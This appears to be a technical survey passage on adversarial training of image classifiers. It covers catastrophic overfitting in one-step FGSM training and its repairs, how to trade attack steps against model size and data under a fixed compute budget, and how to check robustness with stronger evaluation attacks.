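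On ImageNet, a random start can do harm. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found no collapse at budgets of 2 or 4 levels, with or without a random start. At 6 levels, the model with a random start collapsed after about three epochs and finished with 0.1% robust accuracy, while plain FGSM reached 20.6%. They did not repeat the runs with several seeds, so the difference may be partly chance, but it is a reason not to rely on a random start to prevent collapse.

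### Detecting a collapse

Accuracy on the training attack, which most training code already computes, often gives a clear warning when the training loss does not. If this accuracy suddenly jumps, or exceeds accuracy on clean images, the model has probably learned to defeat the attack.

Wong and colleagues used a more direct test. At the end of each epoch, they ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images and looked for a sudden fall in accuracy. Training takes two gradient passes on each of the 391 batches in an epoch, so the test adds about 0.6% to the computation. Accuracy measured on a batch of 128 images has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall of 40 points.

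The test attack needs to be strong enough to detect a loss of robustness. In Pan's experiment, robust accuracy measured with a three-step attack with steps of 2 levels had risen to 86% when ten-step PGD was already defeating the model. Running ten steps on one batch would add only 1.3% to the computation, so there is little reason to use fewer. In another of Pan's observations, one run kept a high accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images after it had lost its robustness on test images, so a test during training can't replace a strong evaluation at the end.

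Pan found that the training attack's direction began to diverge from the PGD direction 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy fell, with the cosine between the two dropping from 0.79 to 0.32 over that period. Measuring this requires running PGD frequently. *SORA* introduces PertAlign, a warning signal that takes less computation. It compares the gradient at the start of the attack step with the gradient at its end. Training already computes the first gradient to make the attack, and can get the second by extending the weight update's backward pass to the input. In one run, PertAlign began to drop about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

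### Recovering from a collapse

The simplest response to the collapse is to stop training and keep the last robust model. This needs no computation beyond the test, but the result is poor. Wong and colleagues' early-stopped models had about 39% to 40% robust accuracy and 71% clean accuracy, 14 points below the clean accuracy of a full run with a random start. The learning rate is usually still high when the collapse comes, so stopping then skips the final part of training, when accuracy improves most. At a budget of 16 levels, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 22.24% robust accuracy from one-step training with early stopping and 30.65% from ten-step training.

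A trainer can instead switch to a stronger attack until the model recovers. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli describe a method from *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (Li and colleagues, 2020) that switches to multi-step PGD when it detects a collapse and returns to the one-step attack afterwards. The amount of computation depends on how often this happens. If a tenth of all batches use ten steps and the rest use one, the average is 2.9 gradient passes per update, about the same as two-step training throughout. The method also requires testing the model often, because a collapse can be complete within a fifth of an epoch.

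Pan recovers from collapse by replacing the current weights with their running average, which many training recipes already keep. In Pan's FGSM run, the averaged model kept 44% to 46% robust accuracy while the current model collapsed. Pan's method measures ten-step PGD accuracy on 1,000 validation images after every epoch and replaces the weights if accuracy is more than 8 points below its best. Accuracy was never more than 6.5 points below its best in healthy runs, but was at least 9.6 points below in the first abnormal epoch of collapsing runs.

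The timing of the reset is critical. With a threshold of 8 points, one run recovered and finished with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, when the average had also deteriorated, and the run finished with 7.94%.

Pan built this method on a one-step recipe with extra penalties that keep the model's outputs on clean and attacked images close together. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, but none did with it, and the runs with the reset averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. The reset was triggered in only one of those four runs, though, so the evidence for it is weaker than these figures suggest. It also can't fix plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights eventually collapse along with the current ones. When Pan tried it there without a limit on resets, the method reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs.

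### Preventing a collapse

Leaving out the projection is one of the ways to prevent collapse that add the least computation. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli started from a random point, took a step of 8 levels, and trained on the result without clipping it to the budget. Robust accuracy at the best checkpoint rose from 43.57% to 47.56%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.35% to 82.66%. The largest budget at which training did not collapse rose from 8 levels to 11. At a budget of 16 levels, the best checkpoint had 25.63% robust accuracy, compared with 32.86% for ten-step PGD.

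This attack changes some pixel values by up to 16 levels when the budget is 8. Its typical change is √(ε²/3 + α²), or about 9.2 levels, which is longer than the FGSM change that causes a collapse. This is further evidence that length alone does not explain the collapse.

N-FGSM, which de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues introduced in *Make Some Noise* (2022), draws the starting noise from a range wider than the budget. It works well on the usual test sets, but on PathMNIST, a collection of small images of colon tissue, *SORA* reports only 1.90% accuracy for it under AutoAttack.

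**Step sizes chosen for each image.** A collapsed model is most vulnerable to changes shorter than the full step, so Kim, Lee and Lee (2020) proposed trying several fractions of the FGSM change on each image and training on the smallest one that fools the model. The search needs only forward passes. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) measured the method's robust accuracy at 51.46% under 50-step PGD but 38.33% under AutoAttack. The usual gap is around 4 to 6 points, so this model probably caused PGD to miss more adversarial examples than it usually does.

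Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested a related attack that estimates the distance to each image's nearest decision boundary and moves just past it. Training with this attack also collapsed, but more slowly, over about 30 epochs. As the boundary moved closer to the images, the attack took shorter steps, so the model trained on changes that were too small.

**GradAlign**, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's penalty, adds λ(1 − gradient alignment) to the training loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. It prevented collapse in all their main experiments, including those with a budget of 16 levels and those lasting up to 200 epochs. λ doesn't need precise tuning. At 16 levels, any value between 0.25 and 4 gave close to the best result, but some runs collapsed with smaller values.

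GradAlign is slow because its update has to differentiate through the gradients themselves. Training took about three times as long as with FGSM, or about six gradient passes per update, which is enough for five-step PGD. At a budget of 8 levels, two-step training was slightly more robust on CIFAR-10 with roughly half the compute. GradAlign is more useful at large budgets, but even then, ten-step PGD was 4.4 points better on CIFAR-10 and 14.3 points better on SVHN. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, Pan and Yao found GradAlign slower and less robust than multi-step PGD.

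**A step size that follows the curvature.** *SORA* adjusts the step size during training according to how much the loss bends. Write g for the gradient at the start of the attack step, p for its sign, and g′ for the gradient at the end. The loss initially rises along p at a rate of ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of g, and at the end of the step it rises at a rate of pᵀg′. If the loss follows a parabola, the ratio v of the second rate to the first shows where its peak lies, and the best step size is

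$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - v}, \qquad v = \frac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

Strictly, α₀ should be the step just taken, but *SORA* fixes it at 0.02, about 5 levels, for stability. If the loss has stopped rising by the end of the step, v is 0 and the next step size is 5 levels. If it is still rising half as fast as at the start, v is 0.5 and the next step size is 10 levels. If the loss is falling by the end, v is negative and the next step size is below 5 levels. The method caps the step size at twice the budget. For a budget of 8 levels, the cap applies when v is above about 0.68.

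*SORA* uses a running average of v from earlier batches to avoid extra gradient passes. It then draws a separate step size between 0 and α* for each pixel value and does not clip the result to the budget.

| Training method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
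| *SORA* | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

On PathMNIST, the adaptive step size accounts for most of the gain. Removing it lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, whereas removing the random draw lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. On CIFAR-10, the rule set the step size to its maximum for almost the whole run, so the method there is essentially unclipped noise with random step sizes.

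The comparison may be unfair to N-FGSM, which used settings that earlier work had found on other data. According to *SORA*, tuning the competing methods for PathMNIST either failed or produced settings that did much worse on data such as CIFAR-10. Worse results on other data matter little to someone who trains on only one kind of image.

### Comparing the repairs

Published results for these methods come from different networks and training schedules. Pan and Yao retrained more than twenty of the methods on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18, 100 epochs and a perturbation budget of 8 pixel levels for each. They ran each method with three seeds and kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under ten-step PGD. Plain FGSM doesn't score zero because of this checkpoint selection.

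| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Standard deviation | Time relative to FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 5.33 | 1.0 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 0.41 | 1.0 |
| Step size chosen for each image | 84.80% | 38.33% | 1.55 | 1.1 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 0.62 | 2.8 |
| Prior-guided start with penalty | 79.72% | 49.89% | 0.08 | 1.3 |
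| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 0.15 | 3.5 |

N-FGSM improves on an ordinary random start by almost 5 points without extra computation, and its results vary much less between seeds. Jia and colleagues' prior-guided method comes within about half a point of multi-step PGD, if enough storage is available.

On CIFAR-10, none of the one-step methods in Pan and Yao's benchmark beat PGD training when both used weight averaging, which is the fair comparison. PGD reached 50.49% in that setting, as shown in the table. The paper concludes that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but on CIFAR-10 they surpass only the PGD run without weight averaging, which reached 44.33%.

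## Spending fewer steps early in training and on large models

Attack steps compete for compute with longer training, more data and larger models. Suppose training runs for E epochs over n images with K attack steps per update, and one gradient pass on one image takes F units of compute. The total is then about

$$C = E\,n\,(K+1)\,F$$

Going from ten steps to four allows 2.2 times as many epochs or images with the same total compute, or a network that needs 2.2 times as much compute per pass. Extra steps make sense only if they add more robustness than those alternatives would.

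The formula slightly overstates the attack's compute, because an attack step needs the gradient with respect to the image but not the weights. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* puts a ten-step training iteration at 9 times the compute of an ordinary one, although its TRADES recipe takes 12 gradient passes.

### Time to reach 45% robust accuracy

Wong and colleagues measured how quickly models trained with different attacks reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained models for various numbers of epochs, fitted the learning-rate schedule to each length, and took the shortest run that reached the target.

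| Training attack | Epochs | Gradient passes per image | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 10 | 80 | 17.5 |
| Free training, 8 repeats | 80 | 80 | 17.4 |
| One step, random start | 15 | 30 | 6.3 |

One-step training needed 1.5 times as many epochs as seven-step PGD, but each epoch took about a quarter of the time. This reduced total training time by a factor of 2.8, close to the 2.7 expected from the number of gradient passes.

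A higher target reverses the ranking. The best one-step model stopped at 46% after 12 minutes, while seven-step PGD reached 51% in 69 minutes. One step is therefore the better choice when only 15 minutes are available for training, and more steps are better when the model must reach 50%.

Most of the speed-up came from changes unrelated to the attack. Mądry and colleagues' original seven-step recipe took 83 hours. Wong and colleagues kept the seven steps but used a smaller network, a much shorter schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, which cut the time by a factor of more than 280 on the same type of graphics card.

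### Depth compared with attack steps

Xie and Yuille varied the step count and network depth on ImageNet. All the models in the table use stored batch-normalization averages for the last ten epochs, and robust accuracy is measured under the 2,000-step targeted attack. The compute figures are based on the assumption that the time for a gradient pass is proportional to the number of layers.

| Layers | Steps K | Relative compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
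|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | 5 | 1 | 66.9% | 37.8% |
| 152 | 30 | 5.2 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| 200 | 30 | 6.8 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| 338 | 30 | 11.5 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| 638 | 30 | 21.7 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

The 25 extra steps increase compute 5.2-fold and add 4.4 points of robust accuracy, but they lower clean accuracy. Going from 152 layers to 638 increases compute 4.2-fold and adds 4.5 points of robust accuracy and 5.1 of clean accuracy, so adding depth is the better use of compute here.

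If the two effects added up, a 638-layer network trained with 5 steps would have about 42% robust accuracy and 72% clean accuracy. It would match the robustness of the 152-layer network trained with 30 steps, using about a fifth less compute. Xie and Yuille did not train that combination, and a deeper network might lose more robustness when trained with fewer steps.

The 638-layer network also takes about four times as much compute every time someone uses it, whereas attack steps add compute only during training. For a model that will classify billions of images, extra attack steps may therefore gain a few points with less total compute than extra layers.

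### Measuring how well an attack has converged

The step count doesn't have to stay the same throughout training. A trainer could save compute by using a weak attack early on, if the model doesn't need a strong one yet. To study this, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, introduced a measure of how close an attack has come to a maximum. They call it the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. For a change δ, with g the gradient of the loss at the attacked image, it is

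$$c(\delta) = \max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty \le \epsilon} (\delta' - \delta)^\top g \;=\; \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \delta^\top g$$

This is the most the loss could still rise if its gradient stayed the same across the box. The loss would then be highest at the corner where every coordinate has moved by ε in the direction of its gradient, which gives the term ε‖g‖₁. The value is zero if the current point is already at that corner or if the gradient is zero.

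In the earlier two-pixel example, the loss is 3 + 0.2δ₁ + 0.02δ₁δ₂ and the budget is 8. FGSM stops at (8, 0), where the gradient is (0.2, 0.16) and FOSC is 8 × 0.36 − 8 × 0.2 = 1.28. After seven PGD steps, the attack is at (8, 4) and FOSC is 0.64. At the best corner, (8, 8), it is zero. FOSC exactly equals the remaining gap in the loss here because the loss is linear along the edge leading to that corner. In a real network, FOSC only estimates the gap.

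A low value doesn't prove that the attack is strong. The attack may have reached only a minor local maximum of the loss, or the model's gradients may be masked, in which case g is close to zero everywhere.

Wang and colleagues tested FOSC on a small CIFAR-10 network that they had trained with ten-step PGD. When they grouped attacked test images by FOSC, the groups with lower values had lower accuracy and higher loss. In separate training runs with 20 attack steps, step sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 gave the most robust models. Attacks with these step sizes also had the lowest FOSC values, although the training losses were almost the same for every step size.

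Wang and colleagues then followed one training run. The attack converged much better at epoch 10 of 120 than at epochs 60 and 100. They suspected that the model was overfitting to strong attacks early on, so they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs. Final robustness improved, and the share of late attacks with a FOSC value below 0.1 rose from under 30% to over 35%. The replacement also saves about 14% of the gradient passes.

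This supports their conclusion that well-converged attacks matter late in training and can do harm early. But the direct comparison uses only one small network. FOSC also grows with gradient size, so its low values early in training may partly reflect small gradients.

Their full method lowers the FOSC threshold steadily from 0.5 to zero over the first 100 epochs, and stops the attack on each image once its FOSC value falls below the current threshold. On a wide residual network, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 48.70%, compared with 45.8% for the model of Mądry and colleagues. Under an attack that targets the margin between the correct class and its closest rival, the figures were 47.27% and 46.8%. Under the more damaging attack for each model, robust accuracy was 1.5 points higher than for Mądry and colleagues' model, while clean accuracy was 2.3 points lower.

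However, stopping early on some images saves little time, because the attack loop keeps running on the whole batch until the last image reaches the threshold.

### Raising the step count during training

Ye, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Amata*, turned the same idea into a way to save compute. Their method sets the number of steps for the whole batch according to the epoch. At epoch t of T, it uses

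$$K_t = K_{\min} + (K_{\max} - K_{\min})\,\frac{t}{T}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\tau}{K_t}$$

The total travel τ stays constant, so the attack can cross the box even at the start of training. On CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues set τ to 20 levels and raised the step count K from 2 to 10, which reduced the step size from 10 levels to 2. Training averages about 7 gradient passes per update instead of 11, so it should take 64% of the usual time. It took 62% when measured.

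| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2 steps | 90.16% | 31.70% | 6,913 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 85.27% | 47.31% | 23,108 |
| FOSC threshold | 85.29% | 47.75% | 26,127 |
| *Amata*, 2 to 10 steps | 85.52% | 47.62% | 14,309 |

The saving is larger when training stops at a modest target, because the early epochs take the least time. *Amata* reached 45% robust accuracy in 3,045 seconds, compared with 6,944 for ten-step PGD. On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 257 categories, raising K from 10 to 20 during training took about 30% less time than 20-step training and came within 0.2 points of its result. Ye and colleagues also combined the method with free training on ImageNet by raising the number of repeats from 2 to 4. This cut the time to reach 30% robust accuracy from 1,318 minutes to 948, and the fully trained model was 0.3 points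 less robust.

These results show that using ten steps throughout training wastes compute, but not that a rising schedule is the best way to save it. A fairer baseline would use six steps throughout, which takes about the same compute as the rising schedule. In Gowal and colleagues' sweep, ten steps gained only 0.75 points over eight and 2.9 over four, so a constant six-step attack might come within a point or two of ten.

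The MNIST results are closer to an equal-compute comparison. Raising K from 5 to 40 during training gave 91.47% robust accuracy in 698 seconds, while a constant 20 steps gave 85.23% in 567 seconds. But if the constant attack used the common MNIST step size of 0.01, its steps could move a pixel by at most 0.2 in total, less than the budget of 0.3. That shorter reach could explain much of the accuracy gap.

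Ye and colleagues explain the rising schedule with a model that has one weight θ and one input x:

$$L(\theta, x) = \frac{\theta^2}{2} - \frac{(x-\theta)^2}{\theta^2+1}$$

For a fixed θ, the loss is an upside-down parabola in x with curvature 2/(θ² + 1). Robust training moves θ towards zero, which makes the parabola narrower. The best step size shrinks accordingly, and an attack with constant total travel needs more steps:

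$$K_t = \frac{2\tau}{\theta_0^2\,e^{-2t} + 1}$$

If θ starts at 2, the best step count rises fivefold during training. Ye and colleagues chose this loss because it steepens as training proceeds, so it illustrates their reasoning but doesn't show that real networks behave the same way. They also plot a real network's loss, which is steeper at epoch 10 than at epoch 1. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that gradients are well aligned at the start of training, which also suggests that short attacks are adequate at first.

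### Starting with clean images

Gupta, Dube and Verma, in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, went further and left out the attack in the first part of training. They had saved a network at successive epochs of ordinary adversarial training, attacked each saved version, and tested the final model on the resulting images. The final model classified the images from early epochs almost as accurately as clean ones, so the early attacks had used a lot of compute to make examples that barely affected it.

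Their method, delayed adversarial training, trains on clean images until the training loss levels off, then switches to ten-step PGD. The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured against ten-step PGD. "Stopped early" means training ended when the loss on clean test images levelled off after the first learning-rate cut.

| Network | Hours, PGD throughout | Hours, delayed | Robust accuracy, PGD throughout | Robust accuracy, delayed |
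|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 14.7 | 7.8 | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| Wide ResNet, stopped early | 10.9 | 4.1 | 49.2% | 53.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 41.0% | 41.1% |
| ResNet-50, stopped early | 5.0 | 1.8 | 42.3% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 37.0% | 40.4% |

Ordinary training of the wide network took 2.2 hours for the same 155 epochs, so the 7.8-hour run must have used clean images for about 85 of them. Delaying the attack never lowered robust accuracy by more than 0.7 points and often raised it. Clean accuracy rose by about a point on the wide network but fell by about a point on the two smaller ones.

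The gains in robustness are less certain than the savings because the evaluation attack is no stronger than the training attack, although tests with up to 100 steps showed a similar pattern. Part of the gain may also come from training on attacked images for fewer epochs, since the wide network was more robust when ordinary adversarial training stopped early. When Gupta and colleagues roughly halved the whole schedule, using PGD throughout took 9.5 hours and delayed adversarial training took 6.8, so the saving fell from 47% to 28%.

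Switching from ordinary to adversarial training at epochs 55 to 85 worked well, but switching at epoch 102 or 120, after the learning rate had dropped, gave worse models. Gupta and colleagues concluded that a fully trained ordinary model is not a suitable starting point.

Later work on ImageNet contradicts this. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, started adversarial training from fully trained ordinary models and gained between 4.5 and 9.9 points of robust accuracy over starting from random weights. The learning rate probably explains the difference. Singh and colleagues raised it again over the first ten epochs of adversarial training, whereas Gupta and colleagues left it low after a late switch, so their model could no longer change much. Adversarial training can therefore start from a downloaded model, as long as the learning rate begins a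 new cycle.

### Few-step recipes for large models

ImageNet recipes with a budget of 4 levels use far fewer steps than CIFAR-10 recipes. All the models that Singh and colleagues compared at this budget were trained with one to three steps. The smaller budget probably helps, since the loss tends to curve less within a smaller box.

Singh and colleagues mainly used two steps of Auto-PGD. On ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network with 28.6 million weights, this gave 46.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 45.4% for two steps of ordinary PGD, but clean accuracy was 1.8 points lower. Auto-PGD's step-size checkpoints can hardly matter in two steps, so the gain may come from its large first step of 2ε.

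*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied few-step training to models with up to a billion weights and a dataset of more than a billion images. Its method, AdvXL, follows light pre-training with more intensive fine-tuning. The largest model, a vision transformer called ViT-g, beat the previous ImageNet record for robust accuracy in the ℓ∞ norm by 11.4 points. The model list published with the code gives its accuracy as 71.0% robust and 83.9% clean, and the number of attack steps as "2/3", which presumably means two in pre-training and three in fine-tuning.

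Using small images in pre-training saved much more compute than using fewer attack steps. ViT-g processed 5.12 billion images of 84 × 84 pixels in pre-training, then 38.4 million at 224 × 224 and 6.4 million at 336 × 336. With patches of 14 × 14 pixels, a pre-training image has 36 patches and a 224-pixel image has 256. If compute is proportional to the number of patches, the small images cut pre-training compute by a factor of seven. Using two attack steps instead of three cut it by a quarter, while ten steps would have taken 3.7 times as much compute as two. Even with these savings, pre-training took about 91% of the total compute, so a third step in fine-tuning added little.

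Wong and colleagues had used a similar approach on ImageNet, starting one-step training with smaller images. An epoch took 20 minutes at first and 96 at the end. With a budget of 2 levels, the whole run took 12 hours and reached 43.4% robust accuracy. Free training took 39 hours with the same lower-precision arithmetic, and its model had reached 43.3%.

The CLIP recipe in *Double Visual Defense* (2025) used a similar number of steps. These large-scale projects show that few-step training can produce very robust models, but none of them compared step counts at equal compute on web-scale data, so they don't establish that two steps are optimal.

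### Scaling laws with a fixed step count

Scaling laws predict how a model's loss falls as its size and training data grow. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* fitted such laws for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using networks with 6 million to 316 million weights and up to 100 million generated images. One of them has the form

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{p}} + \frac{B}{D^{q}} + E_0$$

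Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. B and the floor E₀ also depend on the quality of the generated images.

For one of the better image generators, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.56, and the best dataset size as compute to the power 0.43. With four times the compute, the model should be about 2.2 times as large and the dataset about 1.8 times as large. With poor images, the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27, so more of the compute should go into the model. By following these scaling laws, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* surpassed the previous best model with 20% less training compute.

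All these runs used ten attack steps, so the scaling laws can't be used to determine the best K. They do indicate how much larger the model and dataset could be with a shorter attack. Going from ten steps to five reduces a TRADES update from 12 gradient passes to 7, which frees enough compute to train a 35% larger model on a 26% larger dataset. Knowing whether this would make up for the weaker attack would require a scaling law that includes K.

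The laws also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% under any reallocation, which is roughly what people achieved on the same attacked images. It levels off because some attacks change an image so much that its label no longer fits. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while the best model in the study took a little over 10²¹.

### A worked allocation

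As an example, the table shows results from Singh and colleagues, who varied steps, epochs and model size under otherwise similar conditions. It covers three sizes of ConvNeXt with a modified first layer. Relative compute is the number of gradient passes per image times the model's compute per pass, excluding the ordinary training that came before adversarial training.

| Model | Steps K | Epochs | Passes per image | Relative compute | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
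|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 1 | 50 | 100 | 1 | 71.0% | 46.4% |
| Tiny | 2 | 50 | 150 | 1.5 | 69.1% | 47.5% |
| Small | 2 | 50 | 150 | 2.9 | 74.1% | 52.4% |
| Base | 2 | 50 | 150 | 5.2 | 75.3% | 54.4% |
| Tiny | 2 | 300 | 900 | 9 | 72.7% | 49.5% |
| Tiny | 3 | 300 | 1,200 | 12 | 72.7% | 50.2% |
| Base | 2 | 250 | 750 | 26 | 75.9% | 56.1% |
| Base | 3 | 250 | 1,000 | 35 | 75.2% | 56.3% |

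Suppose a trainer has 12 units of compute, or 1,200 gradient passes per image on the tiny model. Training for 300 epochs with three attack steps would use all of it and give 50.2%. A pass on the base model takes about 3.5 times as much compute, so the same 12 units cover about 345 passes per image, enough for 115 epochs with two steps. The result should lie between the 54.4% measured after 50 epochs and the 56.1% measured after 250, at least 4 points above the tiny model. With ten attack steps, the base model could train for only 31 epochs.

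The choice is closer if the finished model has to be small. The tiny model could train for 400 epochs with two steps instead of 300 with three. Going from 50 to 300 epochs raised robust accuracy by 2.0 points, or about 0.8 points per doubling. At that rate, another 100 epochs would add about 0.3 points, compared with 0.7 for the third step. The third step looks slightly better, but the 0.4-point difference could easily be chance.

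With a budget of 1.5 units, the tiny model could train for 75 epochs with one step or 50 epochs with two. By the same estimate, the extra 25 epochs would add about 0.5 points, while the second step added 1.1. The second step also protects against the collapse that can ruin one-step training.

On the base model, the third step raised robust accuracy by 0.14 points, or seven of the 5,000 test images. It used a third more compute and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points.

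## Checking the model with a stronger attack than it was trained on

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is always an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, because the attack can miss changes to an image that would fool the model. A high score can therefore mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. The training attack is the worst one for telling these apart, because training has adapted the model to it.

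The remedy is to attack the finished model with stronger and stronger attacks, and to see whether accuracy levels off.

### The tests in order

The table gives settings for a CIFAR-10 model with a budget of 8 levels. The thresholds are judgements based on the results discussed below.

| Test | Settings | Ordinary result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the training attack | As in training, but on test images | Well below clean accuracy | Near or above clean accuracy |
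| 2. Add steps | 20, 100 and 1,000 steps of 2 levels | Falls by a few points, then levels off | Still falling in the longest run |
| 3. Add restarts | 5 to 20 runs | Falls by less than a point | Falls by several points |
| 4. Vary the step size | 0.8, 4 and 16 levels | Hardly changes | The 16-level step works best |
| 5. Run AutoAttack | Standard settings | Up to about 5 points lower | 10 or more points lower |
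| 6. Attack without the model's gradients | Square Attack, or changes made on another model | Much weaker than the gradient attacks | Stronger than the gradient attacks |

An image should count as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack run so far. The number of robust images then cannot rise as attacks are added, and each new attack needs to run only on the images still counted as robust.

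A warning sign in the first test usually means catastrophic overfitting. A warning sign in the second or third means the attack was too short or depends heavily on where it starts, so the trainer should keep strengthening it. A warning sign in any of the last three suggests gradient masking, and adding steps to the same attack may never reveal the model's true robustness.

### An ordinary gap

Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST model with 40 PGD steps, then tested it with attacks that varied in the number of steps and runs. Its clean accuracy was 98.8%.

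| Steps per run | 1 run | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Longer runs lower accuracy by 1.1 to 1.4 points and restarts by 2.5 to 2.8, so the two effects are nearly additive. Both may arise partly because the original attack can move only a limited distance. A longer run can reach the far side of the box, and a new start may already be near it. Even the strongest combination, which uses 2,000 gradient passes per image instead of 40, fools the model on only 3.9% more of the images, so most of the robustness is real.

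The CIFAR-10 model's accuracy also drops modestly, from 50.0% under the seven-step training attack to 45.8% under 20 steps and 44.04% under AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein ran on the released version. The 20-step result was already within 2 points of AutoAttack's, and Mądry and colleagues found that changing the 20-step attack's settings did little to lower accuracy further.

Once accuracy has levelled off with more steps, restarts tend to lower it more than extra steps do. *MemLoss* checked a CIFAR-10 model for gradient masking and reported 52.23% accuracy under one run of 40 steps. Extending the run to 1,000 steps lowered this to 52.10%, while 20 runs of 40 steps lowered it to 51.82% with fewer gradient passes.

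### Robustness that disappears with more steps

Xie and Yuille found a much larger gap on ImageNet when they mixed clean and attacked images in each training batch. The table compares these models with ones trained only on attacked images. The last five columns give accuracy under targeted attacks of 10 to 2,000 steps, with a budget of 16 levels.

| Training steps | Training images | Clean | 10 | 20 | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |
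|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Attacked only | 67.0% | 54.0% | 50.5% | 40.7% | 37.5% | 35.9% |
| 5 | Mixed | 78.6% | 41.5% | 17.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 10 | Attacked only | 66.0% | 53.6% | 50.9% | 41.1% | 38.0% | 36.8% |
| 10 | Mixed | 78.4% | 56.6% | 55.1% | 28.8% | 7.1% | 3.2% |
| 30 | Attacked only | 62.3% | 52.5% | 50.0% | 41.7% | 39.6% | 39.2% |
| 30 | Mixed | 78.0% | 56.2% | 53.0% | 35.6% | 26.6% | 20.9% |

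Doubling the evaluation attack from 10 to 20 steps reveals the five-step mixed model's weakness, cutting its accuracy by more than half. The ten-step mixed model's weakness is harder to detect. Its accuracy falls only 1.5 points between 10 and 20 steps, less than that of the model trained only on attacked images, and it appears more accurate than that model on both clean and attacked images. Someone who stopped the evaluation at 20 steps would choose the ten-step mixed model, although a 2,000-step attack reduces its accuracy to 3.2%.

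Doubling the step count once is therefore not enough. The evaluation should increase it by a factor of ten or more, and keep increasing it if accuracy is still falling. The 30-step mixed model loses another 5.7 points of accuracy between 500 and 2,000 steps, so even 20.9% probably overstates its robustness. The 30-step model trained only on attacked images loses 0.4 points over the same range.

Some of the early decline in accuracy may occur because the shorter evaluation attacks could not move far enough. If they used the default step of 1 level, ten steps could cover only 10 levels of a box 32 levels wide. Distance is no longer a limit from 100 steps onwards, and the ten-step mixed model loses most of its remaining accuracy in that range.

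### Logit pairing and the training step count

Adversarial logit pairing, a 2018 method, trains on both clean and attacked images and adds a loss term that keeps the model's logits (its raw output scores) similar for the two versions of an image. The method first appeared to make ImageNet models robust, but an independent study then reduced the accuracy of such a model to 0%.

Xie and Yuille retrained a model with settings close to the original ones. It had 38.1% accuracy under a ten-step attack and 2.1% under 2,000 steps. They then changed the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the starting points and the number of graphics cards, but accuracy under 2,000 steps never rose above 3.3%. Training with 30 attack steps instead of ten raised that accuracy to 23.0%.

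Accuracy under a ten-step attack rose only from 47.3% to 48.8%, so evaluating with that attack alone would have hidden nearly all of this improvement. The 30-step training attack also had more total travel, but a model trained with 20 steps and the same total travel as the ten-step version already reached 19.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from computing more gradients.

Without clean images or logit pairing, increasing the training attack from ten steps to 30 gained only 2.4 points. The effect of the step count can therefore depend on the rest of the training recipe, and an attack that was strong enough before may no longer be once a trainer adds clean images to the batches.

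### The batch-normalization explanation

Xie and Yuille attribute the weakness of mixed training to batch normalization. They suggest that clean and attacked images produce different distributions of the network's internal values, so a mean and variance computed over both together suit neither.

To test this, they gave the network separate batch-normalization layers for clean and attacked images and shared all the other weights. With the layers for attacked images, accuracy against a 2,000-step attack rose from 20.9% to 38.3% for 30-step training, and from 0.0% to 31.2% for five-step training. The two sets of layers had also learned clearly different means and variances.

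Replacing batch normalization with group normalization, which computes its statistics separately for each image, also worked. With this change, the 30-step mixed model had 39.0% accuracy under a 2,000-step attack. Its clean accuracy was 67.5%, about 5 points higher than the model trained only on attacked images.

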